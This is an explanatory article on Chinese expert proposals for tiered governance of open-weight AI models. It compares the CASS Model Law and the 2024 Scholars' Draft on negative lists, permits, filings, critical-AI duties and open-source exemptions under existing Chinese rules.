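# Chinese proposals for tiered governance of open-source AI models

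## What would be tiered, and what rules already apply to releasing a model?

Tiered governance of open-source AI models (分级管理) would make a developer's duties stricter as the grade of the model rises. Chinese legal and policy scholars have worked on this approach since 2023. Developers of ordinary models would have light duties, while the most capable or sensitive models would need an assessment or a licence before release, or would stay unpublished. The scholars' texts are proposals with no legal force. The two that come up throughout the debate are the Model Law, an expert draft from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) under Zhou Hui, and the Scholars' Draft of March 2024, by a group of law professors including Zhang Linghan. In October 2026 the Chinese government published its own proposal, a draft on export control with numerical thresholds for model weights.

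A company in Hangzhou has trained a language model and wants to put it on a download site, where anyone in the world can take a copy. The proposals differ on whether the company may simply upload the files, whether it must first send the regulator a description of the model, whether someone must test the model and a bad result stops the release, and whether the model may be published at all. They differ partly because they sort models differently and partly because they attach different duties to the same kind of model.

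Much of the world's AI now depends on Chinese open models. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), citing research by MIT and the download site Hugging Face, put their share of worldwide downloads over the past year at 17.1%, ahead of the American share of 15.8% for the first time. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone.

### Open weights, and why a release is final

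A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer starts with random values, then repeatedly runs text through the model and adjusts them slightly until it predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to run them has the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). It can also publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model without going through the developer.

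The usual Chinese name for a model released as open weights is 开源模型, "open-source model". The term comes from software and only partly fits. Open-source software comes as source code, which a programmer can read, correct and rebuild. A model's weights can be several hundred billion numbers, and nobody can read them this way or find the ones that cause a particular harmful answer. The weights also come without the training data, so an outsider can run and modify the model but can't remake it from scratch. Stricter definitions of open-source AI therefore also require the code, information about the data and a free licence. If a law exempts "open-source" models from some duty, the exemption covers many more models under the loose definition than under the strict one.

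Release is irreversible because the copies sit on other people's machines. When a company finds a fault in a model on its own servers, it can switch the model off, retrain it or cut off a customer. After a release, it can take down the original page and put up a corrected version, but people with the old files don't have to switch, and the company doesn't know who most of them are. They can also train the model further on their own examples. This "fine-tuning" costs a tiny fraction of the original training, and it can remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

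Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, an article on the events of early 2025, reported that DeepSeek's model failed to block a single harmful prompt in a Cisco test, and added that users could alter the model's safety mechanisms in any case. DeepSeek has since released better models, but anyone who kept the old files still has the one that failed the test.

The same permanence is much of what attracts honest users to open weights. A hospital or university that builds on them knows that no supplier can withdraw the model or raise the price. But it also means that regulators can control the model itself only before it is uploaded. Afterwards, authorities can still act against people who misuse the model, but only case by case and within their own territory.

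### Four things to sort by

To put models into grades, a legislator needs something to measure. The candidates are capability, scale, field of use and training data.

Capability is the tiering criterion closest to what people fear. A tester checks whether the model can, for example, break into a computer network or help with a dangerous experiment. But the result depends on how hard the tester tries, and fine-tuning after release may bring out abilities that the tests missed.

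Scale can mean the number of parameters, the number of users or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For today's language models a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters active for each piece of text, and D the number of pieces ("tokens") in the training data. A developer can work this out from its own records before it runs a single safety test. But compute is a proxy. It measures the effort that went into a model, and the danger that came out may be larger or smaller than the effort suggests.

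Tiering by field of use would separate, for example, a model that recommends films from one that recommends drug doses. Training data matters when it includes medical records, confidential research or other material that its owners would not publish.

The four can put the same model in different tiers. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters, all of them active, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. Its training compute is about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below a rule's upper tier if that tier starts at 10^25. Suppose also that the developer spent the last part of training on virology, including unpublished gene sequences from a partner laboratory, and that testers find the model gives real help in making a virus spread more easily. Its capability would put it in the top tier. Its training data would also make it sensitive, because someone might extract the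 sequences from the weights, which would be a problem even if the model were useless in a laboratory.

A model is hard to tier by field of use before its release, because the developer who uploads the weights does not choose how others will use it. A school might use it to teach biology and a hospital might use it to choose treatments, and a rule based on field of use would treat the two very differently. Tiering by number of users is also hard, since a model has no users on the day of its release and nobody can count the people who later run private copies. Both measures work well for a service that a company operates. A regulator who must decide before the upload can use only capability, compute, parameters and data, plus a guess about likely uses.

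### Filing, assessment, licence and negative list

Each tier then needs a duty. The lightest formal duty is filing (备案), in which the developer gives the regulator certain information and can, in principle, go ahead without waiting for a response. A licence is heavier because the developer must wait for the authority's consent.

A security assessment is an examination of a model's risks before some step such as release. How much it constrains a developer depends on who does it (the developer, a third party or the state) and on whether a poor result blocks anything. A statute might use the same term for a self-assessment that a company only has to keep on file and for one that requires a state laboratory's approval, though these are very different duties.

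Under a negative list, the government lists the activities or models that are banned or need a permit. Anything not listed is allowed, either freely or with only a filing. Release is therefore the default, and officials have to specify what they want to restrict. The longer the list, the less freedom this gives developers.

In practice, a filing requirement works as a licence if the regulator can refuse a filing and a company can't launch until its filing is accepted. The formal difference still matters for the scholars' proposals because, under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry can't create a new licence through its own rules. A licensing tier for open models would need a basis in a national law or in a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet.

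### What the 2023 Interim Measures cover

The existing rules on generative AI have a lower rank. The main ones are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public within China (Zou and Zhang, 2025, *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*). They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

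Regulators added that exclusion after a public consultation on the April 2023 draft, which was not limited to services for the public and would have required providers to fine-tune their models within three months of discovering unlawful content. They also reduced providers' duties. Zou and Zhang interpret the result as an attempt to regulate services closely while leaving the underlying technology room to develop.

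Among other duties, providers inside the scope must use lawfully obtained data and base models, label generated images and video, protect users' personal information, and respond to illegal content by stopping it, retraining the model and reporting to the authorities. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity", roughly those that could sway or organise large numbers of people. The filing describes the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm and the provider's own assessment of it. China therefore already has a kind of tiering, based on a service's potential influence on the public.

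It is arguable whether someone who only publishes weights is a provider. On the narrow reading, a file on a download site generates nothing by itself. The service begins when another person loads the file and opens it to the public, and that person is the provider. On the broad reading, the developer is a provider too. Article 22 defines providers as organisations or individuals who offer services using generative AI, through programming interfaces or by other methods, and critics have complained that this definition is wide enough to include the makers of foundation models (the large general models on which others build).

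The narrow reading seems better, mainly because the duties make little sense otherwise. A developer can't stop a copy of its model that someone else runs from producing illegal text, or suspend a user it doesn't know about. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar content) handle this more neatly by having a separate category for those who supply technical support to a service. Zou and Zhang report calls for similar distinctions in the rules on generative AI.

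The gap in the rules is smaller for the big companies. DeepSeek, for example, offers a popular public chatbot as well as downloadable models, and the chatbot falls under the Interim Measures regardless of what happens to the weights. It is unclear how the rules apply to a laboratory that publishes weights but offers no service, or to a company that publishes a different model from the one behind its chatbot. Even when a company does file, the filing concerns a service to the public in China and was not designed to determine whether the weights are safe to release worldwide.

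The legal position of those who build services on open models is clearer. Just Security described a Hangzhou Internet Court ruling against a platform where users could make pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, with small add-on files that adjust an open image model. The court held the operator liable for contributing to copyright infringement. Because the operator served end users directly, had modified the open-source model for particular purposes and earned money from the results, it owed a duty of care that a more neutral technology supplier would not. By that reasoning, a developer who uploads a general model and takes no part in its use faces fairly little legal risk. The ruling is weak support for that conclusion, though, because it concerned a platform's liability for copyright infringement, and the court did not have to decide what duties the publisher of a base model has.

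### Expert drafts, bills and the missing law

A national AI law could close the gap, and scholars have written several versions of one. These expert drafts (专家建议稿 or 学者建议稿) look like statutes, with chapters and numbered articles. Academics write and publish them in the hope that officials will borrow from them, but officials don't have to respond. Zou and Zhang describe CASS, which released version 1.1 of the Model Law in August 2023, as an influential think tank that regularly takes part in lawmaking. Another draft, from Zhejiang University, appeared in October 2026.

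A bill, by contrast, is formally before the national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), or its Standing Committee, which does most of the legislating between annual sessions. Even a bill may make little progress. NPC delegates submitted 268 bills in 2025, all of which went to special committees, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. Several delegates, including Quan Heng, had called for an AI law at that session, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). Changhao found no meaningful news of such a law in the committees' year-end reports.

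The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading. AI is in neither group. The plan instead lists "healthy development of artificial intelligence" among preparatory projects, for which the bodies concerned are to carry out research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review if circumstances allow. By contrast, an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law is among the 19 first readings, and MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the State Council would submit a draft that year. For AI, the State Council undertook only to speed up "comprehensive" legislation. It had first put an AI law on its agenda in June 2023.

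Officials have sounded more urgent since the summer. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised to speed up the legislative process for an AI law, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) to reduce the burden on companies, ifeng reported, and said that developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang added that China would keep encouraging open AI development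 through the five-year plan that runs to 2030.

Safety standards that cover a model's whole life cycle could well apply to its release. But neither ifeng nor Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported a date for a draft law or any mention of grades for open models. Caixin noted on 4 November that China still had no dedicated national law on AI.

Some scholars close to the process see no urgent need for a unified law. In an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, argued that China should legislate field by field and write a unified law once regulators understand the technology and its uses well enough, because a general statute passed too early tends to contain only vague principles. But within three to five years, he wanted the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment, which bear directly on open models, to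 move from ministry level into higher law to give them more authority.

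## How would the Model Law treat open-source models?

The Model Law, an expert proposal, would require a government permit for AI activities on a negative list and a filing for most others. A developer whose model came under the list would need the permit whether or not it planned to publish the weights. However, since version 2.0 the draft has offered publishers of open-source models reduced or waived liability if their models cause harm.

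Zhou Hui's group has revised the text several times. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, dates version 1.0 to 15 August 2023, version 1.1 to 7 September 2023 and version 2.0 to 16 April 2024. Zou and Zhang date version 1.1 slightly earlier. Version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025). Frequent revision makes sense because an expert draft can become outdated before legislators take it up. In his introduction to DigiChina's forum on version 1.0, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Graham Webster recalls that another CASS team drafted a personal information law in 2005. The effort stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

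### The negative list and the permit

Articles 23 to 32 of version 1.0 set out the permit system. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation of that version commissioned by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Later versions keep the system but renumber many of the articles.

Under Article 23, AI products and services on the negative list would need a permit, and the rest would need a filing. A new central regulator, the National AI Office (Article 12), would take the lead in writing the list and would update it periodically. It would consider how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained and used it. Under Article 73, the regulator would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect.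 The draft contains no sample entries and no numerical threshold.

This test closely resembles the one in Article 21 of China's Data Security Law, which grades data by its importance and by the harm that a leak or misuse would do. It works less well for open models, because people can download them freely and have no need to steal them. To apply the test to open models, the regulator would instead have to consider what people could do with a model once they had it, which the wording probably allows.

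Article 24 requires a permit for research and development of listed models as well as for deployment, although *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the list as one of models that need government permission before deployment. A laboratory would need a permit before it began work on a listed model, even if it never meant to release anything. The regulator could therefore block a model well before its release. If the list is based on capability, this creates a practical problem, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

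Article 25 sets the conditions for a permit. The applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must have specialist staff for quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance, and systems for quality management, data security and ethics review. It must also have "safe and controllable" technical measures, an emergency plan suited to the risks, and adequate premises and funding.

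The application itself (Article 26) must contain:

- a letter of application, with proof of legal status, premises and funding
- proof that the person in charge is a Chinese citizen
- the qualifications of the specialist staff
- the applicant's management, ethics and risk systems, with details of how it runs them
- a catalogue of technical documents and summary records of the technical safeguards
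- a security assessment report on the AI
- anything else that other laws and regulations require.

These conditions mostly concern the applicant. The regulator would see a security assessment, but the draft doesn't specify what findings about a model would justify a refusal. The conditions would also exclude some open-source AI developers, because individual programmers and informal online communities couldn't apply.

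The regulator would have 10 working days to do a preliminary check of the application papers. It would have 45 days from accepting the application to decide, with one possible extension of 10 days. It would have to explain any refusal in writing (Article 27). A developer with complete papers would therefore wait about ten weeks at most. The permit would state its duration and scope. If technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users changed the risks, the holder would have to apply again (Article 29). The regulator could suspend the permit after a major security incident or repeated violations, and revoke it if the problems continued (Article 28).

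### What applies off the list

For products and services not on the list, the provider files within 10 working days of launch (Article 44). The filing includes the provider's name and contact details, the form and field of the service, the types of algorithm, and the provider's own security assessment. If the papers are complete, the authority must issue a filing number within 30 working days (Article 45). The draft gives no grounds for rejecting a complete filing over objections to the model itself. On paper, the provider can therefore launch without prior approval, though officials could still delay the filing by repeatedly finding the papers incomplete.

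Other duties apply whether or not an AI system is on the list. Developers and providers must test security before putting AI on the market (Article 33) and manage risks throughout (Article 38), and providers must audit their compliance at least every two years (Article 46). Article 43 also requires developers of foundation models to, among other things, set up an independent supervisory body made up mostly of outside members and publish a social responsibility report every year. Version 1.0 doesn't define "foundation model" or exempt small ones.

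### Open source from version 1.0 to version 3.0

Version 1.0 contains very little on open source. Article 16 encourages universities, companies and others to build open-source platforms and communities, but the duties and liabilities are the same for open and closed models. Qiheng Chen objected to this in DigiChina's forum, pointing out that open-source models may come from researchers who can't afford continuing compliance work, and that such models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant firms, which usually keep their best models private.

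Version 2.0 partly addressed the objection. In *The making of an Artificial Intelligence Law*, an interview from the European Chinese Law Research Hub, members of the drafting team called open-source governance one of the law's main innovations and said that open source would benefit AI development. They listed four provisions. Article 21 encourages governments and state-owned enterprises to buy open-source AI products that meet national standards. Article 22 authorises the State Council to create special tax incentives for open-source AI. Under Article 59, the national regulator would write compliance guidelines specifically for open-source developers, and Article 71 limits their liability.

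Article 71's conditions for relief from liability depend on what the developer has published. A developer that publishes certain code modules and clearly discloses their functions and security risks bears no liability for damage they cause. A publisher of the AI itself has to prove that it has a sufficiently strict governance system and has implemented the relevant security measures. Even then, its liability "can be mitigated or exempted", so a court could still award some damages. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised the relief as covering open-source AI that developers provide free of charge and with transparency.

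Model weights probably fall under the stricter condition. Version 1.0 includes models in its definition of "artificial intelligence". If that definition still holds, a publisher of weights could not call them a code module and rely on disclosure alone. The value of the relief would then depend heavily on the Article 59 guidelines, because small developers have no other way to know how much governance is enough.

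The drafters said they took some inspiration from the EU's rules on open-source AI. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that the EU's AI Act rewards companies for being "openish" because it exempts systems under "free and open-source licences" without defining the term precisely. The Model Law's relief would encourage the same behaviour unless its conditions are strict. For instance, a company might give away a model's weights and charge for a hosted version. If that doesn't count as free provision, most commercial open-weight developers could get no benefit from the relief.

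Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported that Version 2.0 also proposed open-source AI communities, related guidelines for companies, and rules on handling training data and personal information during development. IAPP also lists a proposed open-source AI foundation. On training data, Article 10 calls for statutory licensing and fair use systems suited to AI. A statutory licence lets a developer use a protected work without the owner's permission in return for payment, while fair use requires neither permission nor payment.

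This difference matters a lot to a developer that gives a model away and has no sales revenue to pay copyright owners. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported that the 2025 update recommends clarifying the fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models. Clearer rules would also make transparency less risky, since a developer that describes its training data in detail helps copyright owners find uses of their work.

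The same update recommends a stronger safe harbour for providers of generative AI services whose models infringe copyright. In version 2.0, a provider could escape liability by labelling AI-generated content, telling users in its terms not to infringe, running an intellectual property protection system that warns or penalises violators, and handling complaints. A company with a chatbot can do all of this, whereas a developer that only publishes weights can put a warning in the licence but cannot penalise violators.

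According to *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, the 2025 version keeps permits and filings based on a negative list. It supports small and medium-sized companies through tax incentives, third-party evaluation and open-source incentives. It also calls for regular checks on whether new and existing rules still suit the technology. Open-source developers would therefore get more help than under version 1.0, but they would still be subject to the permit system.

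### Zhou Hui's 2024 article

Zhou Hui also wrote separately about open models in *Legal Governance of Open-Source Artificial Intelligence Models* (开源人工智能模型的法律治理, 2024), arguing that most open-source problems in AI now concern the models themselves. Zhou therefore says lawmakers should define and classify open-source models, then carefully weigh the benefits and risks. The main benefit Zhou sees is that open source pools resources and lets many people build on each other's work, which has sped up AI development and is changing how the industry makes money. But Zhou also sees challenges to "healthy and orderly" development, and wants open models to stay safe, controllable and within the law.

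Zhou makes five recommendations, drawing on other countries' experience:

1. support the orderly development of open source
2. specify who is responsible for managing risks and what they must do
3. get the various parties involved to develop the field together
4. draw up a negative list
5. promote an international open-source AI alliance.

Zhou favours open source but still wants limits on some of it, as the fourth recommendation shows. A negative list written for open-source models could also be more precise than the Model Law's, which covers products and services however the developer distributes them. It could restrict the publication of certain weights without restricting a hosted version of the same model.

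### Two releases under the draft

Suppose a small Chinese firm trains a 3-billion-parameter model to summarise contracts and puts the weights online for free. The regulator is very unlikely to have listed this activity as one that requires a permit, so the firm would probably not need one.

A developer that only publishes model weights would probably have to file under the Model Law. Article 71 of version 1.0 defines a provider as anyone who offers AI services, or technical support for them, to the public, whether or not for profit. The Interim Measures arguably leave out such a developer, but that argument would be harder to make under the Model Law. The developer tests its model, uploads it, and submits its details and self-assessment within 10 working days. It can keep the model online while it waits for a filing number.

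If the twelve-person firm had released a general-purpose model of the same size, it could have fallen under the foundation-model rules and would then have had to set up an outside supervisory body. According to IAPP, Version 2.0 still requires external supervision and social responsibility reports from foundation-model developers. These requirements would probably be the firm's heaviest burden, and relief from liability would not reduce them.

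A year later, a property company uses the contract model on its leases. The model leaves out a termination clause and a tenant loses money. Under version 1.0, if the tenant sued the twelve-person firm that released the model and showed that it had neglected its duties under the law, the firm would have to prove that it was not at fault (Article 66). Under version 2.0, the firm could also point out that it gave the model away, disclosed the known risks and had a compliance system. It is hard to predict whether such a small firm's compliance system would satisfy the court.

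Suppose a large laboratory wants to build a model that finds and exploits software flaws, an activity the regulator has listed. The laboratory must get a permit before development starts. Suppose it gets one for a hosted service that only approved security companies can use. If it later decides to publish the weights, it must apply again under Article 29, because the change in users and likely uses also changes the risks.

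The second application would be hard to get approved. Article 50 requires providers of listed AI to ensure that humans can intervene or take over at any time while it runs. If the model counts as a foundation model, Article 43 also requires the developer to cut off those who seriously break the law. The laboratory can do neither once it has released the weights. A strict regulator could therefore refuse every open release of a listed model, although the draft does not ban open release.

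Under Article 63, anyone who published a model without a permit would be ordered to stop and fined up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. (The article refers to Article 32, apparently a mistake for Article 24.) The order would come too late once the model was published, and a fine based on revenue would not deter a laboratory that had no revenue.

Article 71 of version 2.0 would not help much either, because it reduces liability for damage, and none of the four open-source provisions that the drafters listed waives the permit. A developer that failed to get a required permit would also struggle to prove that its governance was strict enough. Anyone in China who downloaded the weights and trained them further might need a permit as well, because version 1.0 counts "optimizing models" as development.

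### Criticism and the drafters' answers

The most common complaint in the DigiChina forum was that nobody could tell what would be on the list. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology the drafters wanted to encourage, and found no criteria in the draft to prevent this. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, who was more favourable, also thought the balance between innovation and safety would depend on the list's exact contents. Zhou noted that the draft left open how the list would relate to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews.

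The drafters have a reasonable case for leaving the list out of the statute. Jason Zhou reports that they meant the system to balance safety and development by treating AI differently according to risk, with safety as the minimum. A regulator can update a list much faster than the legislature can amend a law, and a list from August 2023 would by now be badly out of date. The drafters told the European Chinese Law Research Hub that under version 2.0 the regulator would also consider social stability and environmental protection. These factors add reasons for listing something but do little to narrow the list. The drafters could have kept the flexibility and still given developers more certainty, for example by putting a few firm criteria in the law and leaving only the details to the regulator.

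Wang Jun, one of the drafters, answered worries about the burden on business by arguing that "clear and specified obligations" improve the business environment, as Johanna Costigan reported in the forum. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) describes version 2.0 as separating permits from registration so that excessive compliance burdens don't disrupt companies' plans. This is convincing for developers who are clearly off the list. But developers who might be on it can't be sure of their obligations until the list itself is clear, and the open-source developers among them have the most to lose from a wrong guess.

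Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, was more concerned about overlap. A company could face one set of filings and security assessments under the Model Law and another under existing rules, and the draft's division into developers, providers and users doesn't match the roles in data protection law. The drafters replied, in effect, that they were trying to fix this. They described the existing rules as "patches" and their own text as a "tailored suit", and said they had worked existing requirements, such as the labelling of AI-generated content, into it. But companies will still face both sets of rules unless the government repeals or adjusts the old ones when the new law takes effect.

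The proposed National AI Office has a similar problem. The drafters wanted a dedicated national agency because AI touches so many fields. Shi noted that the Personal Information Protection Law had put the internet regulator in charge of coordination, yet privacy oversight stayed split among several ministries. Shi argued that a National AI Office would need specific powers, and that existing bodies would have to give up some of theirs. Otherwise, open-source developers could need permits from the new office as well as from the existing regulators.

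Wang and colleagues call the Model Law centralised and precautionary, in contrast to the Scholars' Draft, which places its extra duties on "critical AI" and requires no advance permits. They credit the central agency with making regulation more coherent, but would prefer China to legislate in phases, with local trials and narrow laws for urgent problems before a comprehensive one. All five of their names appear to match names among the 30 listed drafters of version 3.0. That makes their preference for phases more telling, since a nationwide negative list is difficult to try out in one province when weights published under a lenient local trial would be available everywhere else the same day.

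*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, raises a more basic objection to the list. It warns that legislation built only around lists of risks may stop reflecting how AI capabilities develop. The regulator could reduce this danger by defining the list's entries according to what a model can do and revising them often.

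## How would the Scholars' Draft treat open-source models?

The Scholars' Draft would impose extra duties on "critical AI" (关键人工智能), a category that includes very large foundation models. It would also exempt free open-source AI from the whole law. A very large free open-source model could fall under both rules, and the draft has no clause on which prevails.

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a proposal with 96 articles on subjects from computing infrastructure to self-driving cars. Six of the seven drafters are legal academics. The other, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the text as not enacted in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars'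 Draft)* (2024).

Six of the drafters explained their choices in short essays collected in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (May 2024). The essays are useful where the draft's articles are unclear, though they don't always match the articles or one another.

### What counts as critical AI

Article 50 lists four kinds of critical AI:

1. AI applied to critical information infrastructure
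2. AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests such as life, freedom and dignity
3. foundation models that have reached "a certain level" in compute, parameters and scale of use
4. other cases that laws and administrative regulations prescribe.

The infrastructure and personal-rights criteria depend on how a model is used. Critical information infrastructure means the networks behind services such as electricity, transport and banking. If a power company runs an open model in its control room, that system is critical. The draft doesn't specify whether the base model becomes critical too. It would make more sense to count only the power company's own system as critical, because otherwise a publisher would take on new duties whenever a stranger used its model for something sensitive.

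The foundation-model criterion concerns scale, but it is unclear whether a model must reach the required level on all three measures. If it must, no model could be critical on the day its weights first go online, because nobody would be using it yet.

In Zhang Linghan's essay, the same category covers foundation models that reach a certain level of capability. Article 50 has no capability test, so Zhang may be treating scale as a stand-in for it. The virology model from the first section shows how scale could fail as a stand-in. It used about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and gave real help in making a virus spread. If regulators set the compute level above that figure, the model would not meet the foundation-model criterion. They could argue that it meets the personal-rights criterion because it endangers life, but that criterion seems to have been written for systems that affect identifiable people,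 such as medical AI. Otherwise, the State Council could add such models by regulation.

Regulators would also have to set all the numerical thresholds. Under Article 61, they would grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest, or people's rights, and adjust the standards as technology and uses changed. Zhang argues that this avoids uniform rules for very different systems. Cheng and another drafter, Zheng Zhifeng, expect or prefer a law that is "coarse rather than fine". Zhang's law journal article *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) similarly recommends a statute of general provisions that lawmakers improve step by step.

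As with the Model Law's list, regulators could update these numbers more easily than the legislature could amend a statute. But a company planning its next open model could not tell from the law whether the model would be critical. It would also have trouble finding out which department to ask, because Article 59 divides supervision among existing departments by field, and a general-purpose model belongs to no single field. Cheng cites a British white paper that makes this point and calls for stronger central coordination. The draft creates a national coordination mechanism (Article 58), which would help write the rules on critical AI, but it does not specify which department would designate a general-purpose model as critical.

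### What the developer of critical AI must do

The extra duties are in Articles 51 to 57. Most apply to both developers and providers, but only providers have to register.

| Duty | Article | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Build security measures into the system | 51 | During planning, construction and use |
| Set up a security management body and name a responsible person | 52 | No deadline |
| Register on the national AI supervision platform | 53 | Within 7 working days of a notice of designation |
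| Assess security risks, fix problems and report to the regulator | 54 | At least once a year |
| Monitor risks and disclose them to users | 55 | Promptly after finding a risk |
| Prepare an emergency plan, and report security incidents | 56 | Plan in advance; report promptly after an incident |
| Report a merger, division or dissolution | 57 | Promptly |

None of these duties requires the regulator's consent before release. The authorities first identify a system as critical and announce the result (Article 62). After the provider registers, the department has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material, and Article 53 gives no grounds for refusal.

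The draft also does not require developers to tell the authorities when they are about to finish a very large model. A laboratory could publish its weights in March, receive a notice of designation in June and register a week later. Thousands of people could have copied the model before the regulator had complete information about it. Requiring developers to report when training passes a set level of compute would solve much of this problem without creating a licence.

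The only mandatory check before release applies to all AI, critical or not. Article 42 requires developers and providers to assess security risks before they provide a product or service. They must consider possible bias, effects on the public and on individuals, whether the required ethics review took place, and whether the safeguards are lawful, effective and suited to the risk. They can do the assessment themselves or hire a third party. They must keep the report for at least three years, but they don't have to submit it or wait for an answer. If the product changes significantly, they must repeat the assessment. Article 43 also requires them to report major security incidents, whether or not the AI is critical.

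Developers of large language models might face another set of duties under Article 77, which covers 通用人工智能, translated in the English version as both "general AI" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields, which could describe many ordinary chatbots. Developers would have to use "value alignment" and other techniques to make such AI safe, assess it regularly, and report the results to the regulator. Article 77 has no size threshold, so the developer of a fairly small open model could have to submit safety reports even if the model was not classed as critical.

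If the critical-AI duties did apply to open weights, a publisher could easily appoint a responsible person, register and carry out yearly assessments. But it would have no list of users to warn about a newly discovered risk, and it could not use the power in Article 56 to interrupt operation in an emergency. The state's regular assessments and random inspections of critical AI under Article 62 would be easier, because inspectors could test a published model without the publisher's help.

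For serious violations, Article 82 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Regulators could also order a business to suspend operations.

### State support and the open-source exemption

Under Article 19, the state would support open-source platforms, communities and projects, and encourage companies to publish software source code, hardware designs and application services. The article doesn't list model weights among the things to publish, although "open source projects" is probably broad enough to include them. The state would also encourage agreements to settle licensing, intellectual property and responsibility.

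Article 95 is much more important. It excludes personal or family use of AI, AI research, and "free and open-source AI" from the law. In English, "free" software can mean software that costs nothing or software that users may change and share. The drafters' essays use 免费, which means free of charge.

The draft does not define "open-source", a problem that Kazeeva also found in the EU's rules, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model released without its training data, or one whose licence bans certain uses. Many developers also give away a model's weights and charge for a hosted version. The article doesn't distinguish between the two, though the natural solution is to exempt the downloadable model but not the paid service, since customers of the service are not getting free AI.

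Han Xuzhi, the drafter who explained the law's scope, gave two main reasons for the exemption: publishers of open models can't effectively control what others do with them, and extra duties would damage an ecosystem on which the AI industry depends. The first reason is a good argument against making publishers monitor users or shut down harmful services. It is a weaker argument against requiring tests before release, when the publisher still has complete control of the model and can test it just as a closed developer would. The second reason is a stronger argument against such tests, because even a modest assessment may be too much for a volunteer project, but it applies less to a company that has already spent millions on training.

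A complete exemption would also take some benefits away from open-source developers. Article 24 lets developers train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if they identify the source, use the data for a different purpose, and do not unreasonably harm the owner. If the law doesn't apply to free open-source AI, its developers could not rely on that rule, while closed companies could. The drafters probably meant to lift the duties and keep the benefits, but Article 95 as written removes both.

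Despite the exemption, an injured person could still sue under the Civil Code, and data protection law would still apply. If someone used the free weights to run a public chatbot in China, the Interim Measures would cover the chatbot.

### When a free open model is also critical

Article 50 of the Scholars' Draft classifies a foundation model as critical AI if it exceeds a level set by regulators, while Article 95 exempts free open-source AI from the law. A free open-source model above that level would fall under both articles, and neither refers to the other.

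On one reading, the rules on critical AI do not apply to a model exempted by Article 95, because that article determines what the law covers. The exemption has no exception for large or dangerous models, and the drafters could easily have written one. The EU's AI Act, for example, withdraws its open-source exemption from general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Cheng's essay discusses the EU's special attention to these models, so the group knew of the idea. It would also be hard to justify a heavy fine on a publisher that had relied on the plain words of Article 95.

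The other reading gives priority to the rules on critical AI. Article 50 covers foundation models above a certain scale without distinguishing open from closed ones, and the purpose of the critical AI category is to supervise the AI that could do the most harm. Article 90 also contains a separate liability exemption for open-source foundation models, which would be unnecessary if the law already excluded every open-source model. But supporters of the full exemption can reasonably reply that Article 90 may be there for open-source models that are not free of charge.

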